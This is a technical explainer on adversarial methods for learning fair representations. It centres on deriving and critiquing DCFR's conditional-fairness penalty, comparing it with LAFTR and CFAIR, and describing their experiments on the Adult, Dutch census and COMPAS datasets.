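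With so few steps, nobody knows how close the adversary is to optimal. Any particular adversary scores at most V, so its score during training is only a lower bound on the total variation distance, whereas the theorem requires the distance itself or an upper bound on it.

### CFAIR and the cost of one adversary per level

Zhao and colleagues' method, CFAIR, also targets equalized odds, but it trains a separate adversary for each value of Y. Each adversary minimizes its balanced error rate, defined here as the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. The minimum of this sum is 1 minus the total variation distance, so CFAIR and LAFTR penalize the same quantity when their adversaries have unlimited capacity. They differ when the networks are small, because LAFTR's single adversary must fit both outcomes with one set of parameters.

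CFAIR also trains its predictor on the balanced error rate, to equalize the groups' overall error rates. Under equalized odds, those rates differ by the gap in base rates times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. On Adult, the other methods left an error gap of about 12 points. CFAIR nearly closed it at the highest λ, but made more errors in total. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by US defendants, CFAIR lost the least accuracy of the methods compared.

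Zhao and colleagues tested a variant with an ordinary predictor loss and found a smaller equalized odds gap on Adult than LAFTR's. They credit the separate adversaries and the use of log loss instead of L1. Both changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Training two adversaries is feasible, but a conditioning variable with 100 levels needs 100 of them, and a mini-batch has far too few examples per level to keep each adversary near its optimum. Xu and colleagues call this impractical and instead adapt LAFTR for their experiments by replacing Y with F.

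LAFTR's single adversary avoids the need for extra networks, but data can still be scarce because the equalized odds loss averages within every combination of group and outcome. This happens even with the two groups and two outcomes in Adult. Women with high incomes make up about 3.7% of the dataset, so a random mini-batch of 64 contains two or three of them on average, and about one in eleven batches contains none.

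### LAFTR's experiments

To test LAFTR, Madras and colleagues trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained a new classifier on Z with no fairness term. On Adult, with gender as S, the encoder trained for a given criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the permitted gap was small. For demographic parity, it also did better at small gaps than an encoder trained against an adversary with log loss. Results were uneven elsewhere on the trade-off curve, which they attribute to unstable training.

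The second experiment used insurance claims and medical records for more than 60,000 patients, with S indicating whether a patient was over 70. The team trained an encoder for equalized odds with respect to a general index of illness, then trained classifiers on Z to predict claims for ten specific conditions. LAFTR gave the smallest equalized odds gap on seven of the ten tasks, and its gap was on average about 20% smaller than that of classifiers trained directly on the data. Training with an adversary that received only predictions did not transfer well, giving gaps similar to those of an ordinary regularized network. LAFTR's gaps were still far from zero on some conditions, such as metabolic disorders, where the two gaps summed to 0.44.

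The paper also reports an early check on the adversary, in which a new network trained on LAFTR's Z predicted the age group with 76.1% accuracy. Always choosing the larger group gives about 74%, and a representation trained without fairness gives 78.7%. This is weak evidence in either direction, because equalized odds allows Z to carry information about age through Y, and because overall accuracy misses the dependence in the Adult example. A proper check would measure balanced accuracy among patients with the same outcome.

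### When a fresh classifier recovers S

The main objection to this approach is that a weak adversary understates the dependence. The encoder then learns to defeat that network, but a different classifier can still predict S from the representation. Madras and colleagues anticipated this, noting that a data owner with a weak adversary will underestimate how unfair a vendor could be. Their adversary for the Adult dataset had one hidden layer of 8 units.

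Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, tested the objection by training eight methods on six datasets for demographic parity. They then used automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of classifier and their settings, to predict S from each Z. For one method, an adversarial classifier, S could still be predicted well above chance at many settings of the penalty weight, even on COMPAS, where the method's decisions were fair.

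Cerrato and colleagues suggest an explanation for that combination. When S and Y are correlated, a poor predictor also treats groups fairly evenly, so a weak final stage can hide what Z contains. This may be tolerable for someone who will only use that predictor, since they can measure its gap directly on new data, but it defeats the purpose for a data owner who releases Z.

More recent results are consistent with this. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examines a language model's representations as it summarizes health records. Training against a two-layer adversary reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at recovering the patient's recorded gender from 76.9% to 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%. A logistic regression is simpler than the adversary, so the adversary wasn't too small to detect the remaining information. Either the adversary was far from its optimum or the penalty was too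 weak to make the encoder remove the information.

The strength of the classifier used to check the representation matters just as much. *FairSplit* (2026) divides a model's representation into a "fair" part and a "sensitive" part. On image features from pretrained CLIP, a linear classifier recovered S from the fair part with a balanced accuracy of only 50–64%, but a network with two hidden layers of 256 units recovered S in every setting. A designer who ran only the linear check could easily have concluded that the fair part contained almost no information about S.

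In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) conclude that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information accurately. None of the methods they tested, including an adversarial one on chest X-rays, achieved exact independence. They suspect that some benefits earlier studies credited to removing S came from removing it only partly.

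### Stronger adversaries and certified encoders

The simplest remedy is to take several adversary steps for each encoder step. This helps if the adversary has not reached its optimum, but it takes more computation and can't make up for a network that is too small. A much larger adversary, however, can memorize which training record belongs to which group and score close to 1 even when Z and S are independent. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) proposes a way to stabilize adversarial training and suggests using several adversaries of increasing strength, but acknowledges that a strong adversary may still find what a weak one missed.

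*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) instead restricts the adversary to a kind of model whose optimum has a formula. The encoder then always trains against the best adversary of that kind, though a different kind of model may still recover S. The paper reports 83.8% accuracy on Adult's income task with almost no leakage of gender. But it measures leakage by how far a gender classifier's accuracy departs from 67.83%, roughly the share of men, and a representation made up only of people's true incomes would pass that test even though income is correlated with gender.

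Cerrato and colleagues recommend changing the encoder. They prove that a deterministic network whose layers are one-to-one keeps all the information about S in its input. They assume too readily that ordinary layers are one-to-one, since a layer with fewer outputs than inputs can give different people the same output. On a finite dataset, however, almost any choice of weights keeps distinct records distinct. The theorem does not cover encoders that add random noise or round Z to a few values, and in the experiments the recovery of S from such encoders fell towards chance as the penalty weight increased.

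A certified encoder removes the need to search for an adversary. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses invertible networks, which let the designer calculate the density of Z from the density of X and then compute the total variation (TV) distance directly. No adversary's balanced accuracy can exceed (1 + TV)/2. Parikh and colleagues used this method on five tabular datasets. On Adult, the distance was about 0.10, which limits any adversary to a balanced accuracy of about 55%.

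The certificate depends on how well the designer has estimated the density of X in each group. Cerrato and colleagues note that the method also requires S for every new person it encodes.

A certificate for demographic parity also offers no protection given Y. On Dutch census data, Parikh and colleagues measured how well a classifier could recover sex by the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The flow reduced this from 0.77 to 0.52 overall, but among people with the same outcome it rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and the equalized odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31. They had deliberately widened the difference in base rates, which increases the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

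Their class-conditional version aligns the groups separately within each outcome. On the Dutch data, it reduced recovery within outcomes to 0.56 and lost almost no predictive performance. On Adult, the paper's tables are inconsistent, with an average of 0.55 in one and values from 0.78 to 0.83 in another. This version also treats each level of the conditioning variable separately, so it would run into the same shortage of data as CFAIR if F had a hundred levels.

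## DCFR: a penalty that works for any conditioning variable

CFAIR needs a separate adversary for each level of the conditioning variable, and LAFTR needs a separate average for each combination of level and group. DCFR uses one adversary, which receives Z and F together, and one average over the whole batch. It replaces the division into levels and groups with a weight that depends on F. For a binary sensitive attribute, Xu and colleagues derive this weight from Daudin's theorem.

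### From Daudin's theorem to Q(h)

They start from the version of the theorem that centres the functions of Z. It says that Z ⊥ S | F if and only if

$$E[u(S)\,\tilde h(Z,F)]=0\quad\text{for all } u \text{, and all } \tilde h \text{ centred given } F.$$

This version of the condition becomes much simpler when S is 0 or 1, so it may suit training even though Z changes with every update.

Any function of a binary S can be written as u(S) = a + (b − a)S, where a and b are its values at 0 and 1. The constant a contributes nothing because h̃ has mean zero. The remaining term contributes a multiple of E[S h̃], so S is the only test function of S needed.

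The centring constraint goes next. Take any function h(Z,F) with finite mean square and let h̃ = h − E[h | F]. Every centred function arises in this way. Writing p(F) for P(S=1 | F), we get

$$E[S\tilde h]=E[Sh]-E\big[S\,E[h\mid F]\big]=E[Sh]-E\big[p(F)\,E[h\mid F]\big]=E[Sh]-E[p(F)\,h].$$

The second equality replaces S with its mean given F, which is legitimate because E[h | F] depends on F alone. The third uses the same rule in reverse. So Z ⊥ S | F if and only if

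$$Q(h)=E\big[(S-p(F))\,h(Z,F)\big]=0\quad\text{for every square-integrable } h.$$

The centring has moved from h to S, so the only auxiliary regression is that of S on F. (Xu and colleagues write Q as a difference of two averages, one for each group. It is the same quantity, since S − p(F) equals P(S=0 | F) for members of the privileged group and −P(S=1 | F) for everybody else.)

The residual S − p(F) is the part of S that F does not predict. If 95% of the applicants for a construction job are men, the residual is 0.05 for a man and −0.95 for a woman. Conditional independence requires this residual to be uncorrelated with every function of Z and F. In *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022) use the same condition more generally, to test whether a variable improves the prediction of a response once other variables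 are known. Here S is the response, F is already known, and Z must not improve the prediction. They point out that this condition is normally weaker than conditional independence, because it concerns only the mean of the response, but that the two are equivalent when the response is binary.

The function h must receive F as well as Z. In the one-sided condition given earlier, functions of Z alone were enough because the functions of S could vary freely with F. Here the S side is a single fixed residual, so h has to vary with F instead. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (2026) explains that averaging conditional covariances over the conditioning variable can establish only what Daudin called weak conditional independence, even with all functions of the other two variables. The university whose two equal departments favour opposite sexes, at 60% against 40%, has this weak property.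 An adversary that receives only the admission decisions scores zero. If it also receives the department, it can predict "man" for those admitted to the department that favours men and for those rejected by the other. With equal numbers of men and women in each department, it scores 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

For a fixed h, the average of (Sᵢ − p(Fᵢ))h(Zᵢ,Fᵢ) over a mini-batch is an unbiased estimate of Q(h). Each person contributes to this average even if nobody else in the batch has the same F, so F can be continuous or have thousands of levels. Sparse cells still make it harder to estimate p(F) and train the adversary, because both the estimate and the adversary must generalize between people with similar values of F.

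### The supremum as a penalty

Q is linear in h, so if some h gives 0.01, then 1,000h gives 10, and the largest value over all functions is either zero or infinite. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict h to values between 0 and 1 and define the regularizer as

$$L_{\text{fair}}(Z,F,S)=\sup_{0\le h\le 1}|Q(h)|.$$

Restricting the functions to values between 0 and 1 loses no generality. Any bounded function is a constant plus a multiple of a function with values in that range, Q is zero for a constant, and bounded functions can approximate all the others. So L_fair is zero exactly when Z ⊥ S | F. The restriction is also easy to impose on a neural network by applying a sigmoid to its output.

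The absolute value turns out to be unnecessary. For any h,

$$Q(h)+Q(1-h)=E[S-p(F)]=0,$$

so an adversary with a score of −0.03 can reverse all its guesses and score +0.03. The supremum of |Q| is therefore the supremum of Q. By the same symmetry, it makes no difference to the penalty which group carries the label 1.

An adversary that maximizes Q is a classifier trying to guess S. Xu and colleagues make this visible by rewriting Q in terms of a weighted error:

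$$Q(h)=E\big[p(F)(1-p(F))\big]-E\big[w\,|S-h(Z,F)|\big],$$

where the weight w is 1 − p(F) for a person with S = 1 and p(F) for a person with S = 0. The first term does not depend on the model. The second is the adversary's average error, in which each person counts in proportion to how common the *other* group is at that person's level of F. Misjudging one of the few women among the construction applicants costs the adversary 19 times as much as misjudging one of the men, so it gains nothing by guessing "man" for everybody.

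### What the penalty measures

Xu and colleagues leave the penalty as a supremum. It has an exact value, which they do not give but which takes only a few lines to derive. At a single level f, a fraction p(f) of people have the residual 1 − p(f), and a fraction 1 − p(f) have the residual −p(f). The average of the residual times h is therefore

$$p(f)(1-p(f))\,\Big(E[h\mid S=1,F=f]-E[h\mid S=0,F=f]\Big).$$

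The difference in brackets is LAFTR's demographic parity score, computed among people at level f. Its largest possible value is TV(f), the total variation distance between the two groups' representations at that level. Since h receives F, it can follow the best rule for every level at once, and so

$$L_{\text{fair}}=E\big[p(F)(1-p(F))\,\mathrm{TV}(F)\big].$$

Another expression for the same number comes from averaging S over people who share both Z and F. This turns Q(h) into the average of (P(S=1 | Z,F) − p(F))h. The best h is 1 where that difference is positive and 0 elsewhere. Because the difference averages to zero, its positive part is half of its absolute size:

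$$L_{\text{fair}}=\tfrac12\,E\big|P(S=1\mid Z,F)-p(F)\big|.$$

Knowing F gives a best estimate of the probability that a person is a man. The penalty is half the average amount by which also knowing Z shifts that estimate.

With no conditioning variable, p is a constant and the penalty is p(1 − p) times LAFTR's. Xu and colleagues note that rescaling by this factor makes the two methods identical. Without rescaling, DCFR needs a larger λ than LAFTR for the same effect. About 67.5% of the people in their version of the Adult data are men, so p(1 − p) is 0.219 and λ must be about 4.6 times as large.

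For equalized odds, where Y replaces F, the two methods no longer differ only by a common factor. LAFTR adds the distances for the two outcomes with equal weight. ΔEO weights each gap by the number of people with that outcome, and DCFR also multiplies by p(1 − p). On Adult, p, the share of men, is about 85% among high earners and 62% among low earners. A gap among low earners therefore counts nearly six times as much in DCFR as the same gap among high earners, compared with three times as much in ΔEO.

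### Levels where one group is rare

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the groups are the same size, 0.09 when one of them makes up 10% of a level, and 0.0099 when it makes up 1%. It is zero at a level with only one group, which is convenient because ΔCF is undefined there. But the factor means that the level where a model is most unfair can be different under DCFR and ΔCF.

Suppose an employer invites applicants to interview for two kinds of job, with 500 applicants for each. Let F be the kind of job and Z the interview decision, so TV(f) is the gap between the two interview rates for job f.

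| Job | Share of men, p | Men's interview rate | Women's interview rate | Gap | p(1 − p) | Part of ΔCF | Part of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.0125 |
| Construction | 95% | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.0475 | 0.200 | 0.0095 |
| Both | | | | | | 0.250 | 0.0220 |

Construction accounts for 80% of ΔCF but only 43% of the penalty. We can see why from the second formula. Nearly all construction applicants were men to begin with, so the decision changes the probability that an applicant is a man only slightly. An invitation raises it from 95% to 98.3%, and a rejection lowers it to 90.5%. These shifts are small even though a gap of 40 points is a large difference in treatment.

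The weights can lead training to a worse result on the measure the designer cares about. If the encoder closes only the office gap, the penalty falls to 0.0095, but ΔCF is still 20 points. If it closes only the construction gap, the penalty is higher, at 0.0125, but ΔCF is 5 points.

The penalty still gives more weight to each woman who applies for construction work than to each woman who applies for an office job. Inviting ten more women would close the construction gap, and inviting 25 more would close the office gap. In the average over 1,000 applicants, a woman's decision has a weight of 0.95/1,000 in construction and 0.5/1,000 in office work, so each of these invitations reduces the penalty almost twice as much in construction. In ΔCF, the difference is tenfold, because each of the 25 women in construction makes up 4% of her group's rate and each of the 250 women in office work makes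 up 0.4%.

Statisticians arrived at the same weights for a different reason. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2016) is about comparing people who did and did not receive a treatment. Its "overlap weights" weight each person by the estimated probability of being in the other group, as DCFR does, and so emphasize people who could plausibly have been in either group. Among weights that balance the groups' characteristics, overlap weights give the estimated difference the smallest variance in large samples. *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis* (2022) applies them to racial groups and recommends them for descriptive comparisons that control for other characteristics.

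The reason is easy to see at a single level. If individual outcomes have variance σ² in both groups, the estimated gap among n people has variance σ²/(n p(1 − p)), so a level deserves less weight the more unequal the groups are. The women's interview rate in construction rests on 25 people and has a standard error of 8 percentage points. A mini-batch of 100 would contain only two or three of these women on average. Dividing the penalty of 0.022 by the average value of p(1 − p), which is 0.149, gives an overlap-weighted average gap of 14.8 points, compared with 25 points for ΔCF. (The ordinary statistical estimate would let gaps in opposite directions cancel. DCFR's adversary prevents this by reversing its guess where the gap changes sign.)

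Xu and colleagues make a related argument when they compare DCFR with their adaptation of LAFTR, which averages within each combination of F and S, so one woman in construction would have ten times the weight of one woman in office work. They warn that such high weights for small groups may make training unstable, and say that DCFR "treats different groups divided by F equally". This is true only within a level of F, where men and women have the same total weight in DCFR. Office jobs still have more than five times the total weight of construction jobs.

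Low variance is a good property for a training signal, but it weakens what a small penalty can guarantee. Suppose the smaller group makes up at least a fraction m of every level. Then p(1 − p) is never below m(1 − m), and any classifier that uses only Z satisfies

$$\Delta CF\;\le\;\frac{L_{\text{fair}}}{m(1-m)}.$$

If the groups are equal in size at every level of the conditioning variable, a penalty of 0.01 limits ΔCF to 4 points. If the smaller group can be as little as 5% of a level, the limit rises to 21 points, and at 1% there is no guaranteed limit. A published objection to DCFR is based on this weakening of the guarantee.

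A designer who wants every level to count in proportion to its size can divide the residual by p(F)(1 − p(F)). The supremum then becomes the average of TV(F), which is an upper bound on ΔCF with no extra factor. But a woman in construction would have a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and a man there about 1.05, so a few people would dominate many batches. Small errors in p(F) would also matter much more when p(F) is near 0 or 1.

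### Errors in p(F)

In practice the designer has only an estimate p̂(F). Substituting it into Q gives

$$\hat Q(h)=E\big[(S-\hat p(F))\,h(Z,F)\big]=Q(h)+E\big[(p(F)-\hat p(F))\,h(Z,F)\big].$$

If the model is perfectly fair, Q(h) is zero for every h and the adversary can exploit only the error in p̂. It does best by guessing "man" wherever p̂ is below p, which gives a score equal to the average of max(p − p̂, 0) over F. The adversary can reach this score without any information from Z, so the encoder cannot reduce this false penalty. A constant added to the loss does no harm by itself, because its gradient is zero.

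More seriously, an error in p̂ can hide unfairness. Suppose the estimate for construction is 90% when the true figure is 95%. Among applicants invited to interview, 98.3% are men, and among those rejected, 90.5% are. Both figures exceed 90%, so the best adversary guesses "man" for everybody and scores 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.025 from that level. It would score the same if men and women had equal interview rates, so the encoder gets no gradient from the 40-point gap between those rates. If the estimate is 99%, the best adversary guesses "woman" for everybody and scores zero, again regardless of the gap.

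In general, the penalty detects dependence at a given level of F only if p̂ lies strictly between the lowest and highest values that P(S=1 | Z,F) takes at that level. This range narrows as the encoder removes the dependence. In office jobs, it runs from 44.4% to 54.5% when the gap is 10 points and shrinks towards 50% as the gap closes. Any fixed error in p̂ will therefore stop the encoder from improving before it reaches independence. The absolute-error loss causes this problem, and the squared error that Xu and colleagues use instead during training avoids it.

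The size of the errors depends mostly on F. For a categorical F, Xu and colleagues count the members of each group at each level. The residuals then sum to exactly zero at every level of the training set, so an adversary that uses only F cannot score above zero on the full training set. For a continuous F, they suggest any regression method, but the choice matters. *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis* mentions that overlap weights from logistic regression give the two groups identical averages on every variable in the regression. For DCFR, this means the residuals are uncorrelated with each of those variables in the training data. If the regression includes income and its square, the adversary cannot exploit an error that is a quadratic function of income, though it can still exploit a sudden jump at some threshold.

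A very flexible regression can cause the opposite problem by making the penalty zero for any representation, however unfair. If no two people share a value of F, a model that memorizes the training set can set p̂(Fᵢ) = Sᵢ for everybody, which makes all the residuals zero. Fitting p̂ on other data or limiting its flexibility avoids this.

He and colleagues trace the false positives of kernel tests to the same source, errors in the estimated conditional means. Lundborg and colleagues reduce this effect by centring h as well, so that the errors of the two regressions are multiplied together, as in the earlier example of the fair lender. A test needs this extra regression only once, for its chosen h, but DCFR would need it every time the encoder or the adversary changed.

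### Sensitive attributes with more than two values

The derivation used the fact that any function of a binary S is a straight line. If S has K values, such as five ethnic groups, a function of S is a combination of K indicators, one for each group. Conditional independence then requires

$$Q_k(h)=E\big[(\mathbb I(S=k)-p_k(F))\,h(Z,F)\big]=0\quad\text{for every } h \text{ and } k,$$

where p_k(F) = P(S=k | F). One of these conditions is redundant, since the K residuals add up to zero. The auxiliary regression must now estimate K probabilities instead of one.

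The simplest penalty sums the suprema of the Q_k, each of which compares one group with all the others. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) takes this one-versus-rest approach to demographic parity because the number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. Five groups require ten pairwise comparisons but only five one-versus-rest comparisons. The paper reports that a single linear critic (a network that estimates the distance between distributions) worked about as well as a separate critic for each group. It trains the shared critic on one group for ten iterations before moving to the next, so that every group's distance gets optimized.

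Alternatively, the adversary can output K probabilities that add up to 1. *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024) does this for a dataset of faces, with four age groups as the sensitive attribute, and keeps the same training algorithm apart from the adversary's loss. That adversary has no conditioning variable, but the idea carries over to DCFR. The largest possible sum of the Q_k is then

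$$E\Big[\max_k\big(P(S=k\mid Z,F)-p_k(F)\big)\Big].$$

The K differences sum to zero, so the largest is never negative and is zero only when all of them are. The penalty is therefore still zero exactly when Z ⊥ S | F. With two groups, it is twice the original DCFR penalty.

More groups make the weighting problem worse. If three groups make up 60%, 38% and 2% of a level, their one-versus-rest weights p_k(1 − p_k) are 0.24, 0.236 and 0.020. So the same difference between a group and everybody else counts about twelve times as much for the largest group as for the smallest. Combining attributes, like sex with ethnicity, produces many small groups.

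A continuous attribute such as age cannot be encoded as a finite list of indicators. Replacing S − p(F) with S − E[S | F] gives the general condition of Lundborg and colleagues, which concerns only the mean of S. Suppose Z takes one value for people aged 50 and another for people equally likely to be 20 or 80. The mean age is 50 in both cases, so Q(h) is zero for every h even though Z separates the middle-aged from everyone else. Detecting this dependence requires another function of S, such as its square, and guaranteeing independence requires a rich class of functions of S in addition to a rich class of h.

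## Training DCFR, and its results on three datasets

To train with Q(h), Xu and colleagues use three networks. The encoder g computes Z from X and S, the predictor k computes a prediction from Z, and the adversary h guesses S from Z and F. The training problem is

$$\min_{g,k}\;\max_{h}\;\;L_{\text{pred}}(k(Z),Y)+\lambda\,Q(h),\qquad Q(h)=C-E\big[w\,|S-h(Z,F)|\big],$$

where C = E[p(F)(1 − p(F))] and w, as before, is the other group's share at a person's level of F. The adversary's updates lower the weighted absolute error (an L1 loss), and the encoder's updates push it back up. The predictor does not appear in Q at all, so the fairness term acts only on the encoder. The encoder takes S as an input, which means that a deployed model needs to know each applicant's sex or race.

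### Algorithm 1

The procedure has a joint phase (steps 1 to 3) and a fine-tuning phase (step 4):

1. Draw a random mini-batch. With the adversary fixed, take one gradient step on the encoder and predictor to lower the combined loss.
2. With the encoder and predictor fixed, take several gradient steps on the adversary, using the same mini-batch.
3. Repeat for a set number of epochs.
4. Freeze the encoder and train the predictor alone. Stop when accuracy on a validation set has not improved for 20 epochs.

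The adversary takes ten steps for each encoder step on the Adult data and five on the other two datasets, whereas LAFTR's adversary takes one. The encoder's step comes first, so the encoder does not train against an adversary that has just trained on the same people's data.

The pseudocode draws one mini-batch per epoch, so the listed 400 epochs would give only 400 encoder steps if taken literally. An epoch usually means a full pass through the training data. On Adult, with batches of 512, 400 full passes would give about 23,600 encoder steps and ten times as many adversary steps.

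Fine-tuning only fits the predictor more closely to the final Z. It does not remove a constraint on the predictor, because the fairness term never acted on it. If Z ⊥ S | F holds exactly, fine-tuning cannot create a gap between groups at any level of F. But if the groups' representations still differ by a total variation distance of 0.10 at every level of F, the predictor can use all of that difference, and ΔCF can be as high as 10 points. The stopping rule depends only on accuracy.

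### Why the absolute error trains badly

The adversary that maximizes Q is a step function that outputs 1 wherever P(S=1 | Z,F) is above p(F) and 0 wherever it is below, however small the difference.

A neural network can only approximate this. The adversary's output comes from a sigmoid, which approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them and flattens as it gets closer. Its slope is h(1 − h), which is 0.25 at a guess of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a guess of 0.99. This slope multiplies the gradients of both networks. As the adversary approaches its optimum, the encoder's gradient shrinks towards zero, because a small change in Z barely changes the guess. The adversary also becomes slow to change its guess. If an encoder step overshoots, so that the lender now favours women at high incomes, the adversary has to move its guess from 0.99 to near 0, starting where the sigmoid is almost flat. Xu and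 colleagues report vanishing gradients of this kind and replace the absolute error with a squared one.

### The squared-error surrogate

The new score and penalty are

$$Q'(h)=C-E\big[w\,(S-h(Z,F))^2\big],\qquad L'_{\text{fair}}=\sup_{0\le h\le 1}Q'(h).$$

The squared error rewards moderate guesses. Let a(z) and b(z) be the densities of Z for S = 1 and S = 0 at one level of F. The weights make the two groups count equally there, and the best guess is a/(a + b). In the loan example, 80% of high-income men and 60% of high-income women get a loan, so the best guess is 0.8/1.4, or 0.57, for an approval and 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, for a refusal. Both guesses approach 0.5 as the gap closes, and that is where the sigmoid is steepest. (The remedy is incomplete. If the two groups' representations do not overlap, the best guesses are again 0 and 1, and the encoder's gradient still vanishes.)

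Xu and colleagues justify the change by proving that L′_fair is never smaller than L_fair. For h between 0 and 1, h² ≤ h and (1 − h)² ≤ 1 − h, so every squared error is at most the matching absolute error, and Q′(h) ≥ Q(h) for every h. The maximum of Q′ is therefore at least the maximum of Q. They conclude that "L1 loss will decrease synchronously with L2 loss".

That conclusion does not follow from the theorem. An upper bound can fall while the quantity below it rises, and this bound never gets near zero. Under conditional independence L_fair is zero, but the best squared-error adversary guesses 0.5 for everybody. Each squared error is then 0.25, the average weight is 2C, and

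$$L'_{\text{fair}}=C-\tfrac14\cdot 2C=\tfrac{C}{2}.$$

For all the theorem shows, some unfair representation might have a lower surrogate penalty than a fair one.

### The surrogate's exact value

A short calculation rules this out. At a level f, the adversary's weighted squared error is

$$p(f)(1-p(f))\int\big[a(1-h)^2+b\,h^2\big]\,dz.$$

Substituting the best guess h = a/(a + b) turns the integrand into ab/(a + b). Since 4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)², and each density integrates to 1,

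$$\int\frac{ab}{a+b}\,dz=\frac12-\frac14\,\Delta(f),\qquad \Delta(f)=\int\frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}\,dz.$$

Averaging over F and subtracting from C gives

$$L'_{\text{fair}}=\frac{C}{2}+\frac14\,E\big[p(F)(1-p(F))\,\Delta(F)\big].$$

Δ is the triangular discrimination, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. The surrogate is therefore smallest exactly when Z ⊥ S | F, as the designer wants. The constant C/2 has no gradient, so it does not affect training, but anyone monitoring the penalty should subtract it first. In the earlier interview example with office and construction jobs, L′_fair is 0.0770, of which 0.0744 is the constant.

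The excess over C/2 also limits the original penalty. At each level, Δ lies between 2TV² and 2TV, and averaging these bounds over F gives

$$\frac{L_{\text{fair}}^2}{2C}\;\le\;L'_{\text{fair}}-\frac{C}{2}\;\le\;\frac{L_{\text{fair}}}{2}.$$

If the excess goes to zero, so does L_fair. This is the guarantee that the published theorem lacks.

Even so, the two penalties can move in opposite directions along the way. Suppose there is one level, with as many men as women. In a first representation, 10% of men carry a mark that no woman has, 10% of women carry a mark that no man has, and everybody else looks the same. The total variation distance, which is the largest gap between men and women that a predictor could produce, is 0.10. L_fair is 0.025 and the surrogate's excess is 0.0125. A second representation contains only a decision that favours 60% of men and 40% of women. The distance doubles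 to 0.20 and L_fair doubles to 0.05, but the excess falls to 0.005, because the squared error gives a larger penalty for revealing the sex of a few people with certainty than for giving a slight hint about everybody's.

### Large gaps, small gaps and errors in p(F)

For a yes-or-no decision with rates r₁ and r₀ in the two groups,

$$\Delta=\frac{2\,(r_1-r_0)^2}{(r_1+r_0)(2-r_1-r_0)},$$

so the surrogate grows with the square of the gap, whereas L_fair grows in proportion to it. This partly corrects the weighting problem described in the previous section. In the interview example, the construction gap accounts for 76% of the surrogate's excess, compared with 43% of L_fair and 80% of ΔCF. Closing that gap lowers the excess from 0.0026 to 0.0006, while closing the 10-point office gap lowers it only to 0.0020. L_fair ranked these two changes the other way round.

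The squared penalty pulls less strongly towards fairness as the gap shrinks. This prevents the jumping back and forth across zero that the absolute error can cause, but if a slightly wider gap lets the model predict slightly better, some gap will remain at any finite λ. Near zero, the gain in prediction is roughly proportional to the gap and the penalty to its square, so doubling λ halves the remaining gap without removing it. With the absolute error, a large enough λ could in principle remove the gap completely.

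The surrogate also tolerates errors in the estimate of p(F) much better. In the earlier construction example, estimating the share of men at 90% instead of 95% hid the 40-point gap from the encoder. With the squared error and the same wrong weights, the adversary's best prediction is 0.86 for applicants invited to interview and 0.51 for those rejected, but it would be 0.68 for both if the gap closed. The predictions differ as long as the gap exists, and the encoder can lower the adversary's score by closing it.

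This holds for any estimate strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if a designer sets p(F) to 0.5 for everybody, the weights are all equal, and the adversary's smallest squared error is half the average variance of S given Z and F. That variance is largest when Z adds no information about S beyond what F provides, which for a binary S means that Z and S are conditionally independent given F. So with squared error instead of absolute error, the weights that Xu and colleagues derived from Daudin's theorem determine only how much each level of F counts. The minimum is at conditional independence because the adversary receives F.

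### LAFTR-CF, the baseline for conditional fairness

Xu and colleagues call their adaptation of LAFTR, with F in place of Y, LAFTR-CF. Its adversary maximizes

$$L_{CF}(h)=m-\sum_i\frac{|h(Z_i)-S_i|}{n(F_i,S_i)},$$

where m is the number of levels of F and n(F_i, S_i) is the number of people who share person i's level and group. Rearranged, this is the sum over levels of the difference between the groups' average guesses. Every level counts equally, whether it contains ten people or ten thousand.

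The adversary in this formula receives Z but not F. Madras and colleagues similarly omit Y from their printed formula for equalized odds, but they add in a footnote that the adversary takes Y as an input. There is no such footnote for LAFTR-CF. According to the appendix on experimental details, the baselines' adversaries receive only the encoder's hidden layer, and only DCFR's adversary gets additional inputs for the levels of F.

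Without F, opposite biases can cancel. Suppose a firm has 900 applicants for sales jobs and 100 for legal jobs, and half of each group are men. Its model invites 60% of men and 40% of women in sales, and 50% of both in legal. If Z contains only the decision, the LAFTR-CF adversary does best by guessing "man" for everyone invited, and it scores 0.2 for sales plus 0 for legal. ΔCF is 18 points. Treating men and women equally in sales would bring the score to zero. So would leaving sales alone and inviting 40% of men and 60% of women in legal. The differences would then be +0.2 and −0.2, so no guess based on the decision alone would score above zero, but ΔCF would rise to 20 points. The change in legal affects the decisions for far fewer people, so it may well reduce accuracy less.

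In DCFR, the adversary can guess "man" for invitations in sales and "woman" for invitations in legal, so L_fair rises from 0.045 to 0.05. The squared loss does not fix LAFTR-CF, because the opposite differences in sales and legal cancel before the adversary guesses. A Z that reveals which job a person applied for can help, since the adversary can then use a different rule for each job. Real representations often carry some of this information, so the cancellation will usually be partial.

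Giving F to the LAFTR-CF adversary would solve the problem without changing the weights. With the squared error, the adversary's best score would be m/2 plus a quarter of the sum of Δ(f) over the levels. This score is also smallest exactly when conditional independence holds. Small groups would still have high weights.

### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested DCFR on three datasets:

| Dataset | Model predicts | Sensitive attribute | Conditioning variable | Levels | Training records | Test records |
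|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Gender | Occupation | 14 | 30,162 | 15,060 |
| Dutch census | Prestigious occupation | Gender | Education | 7 | 27,060 | 11,595 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Race | Charge degree | 2 | 4,321 | 1,851 |

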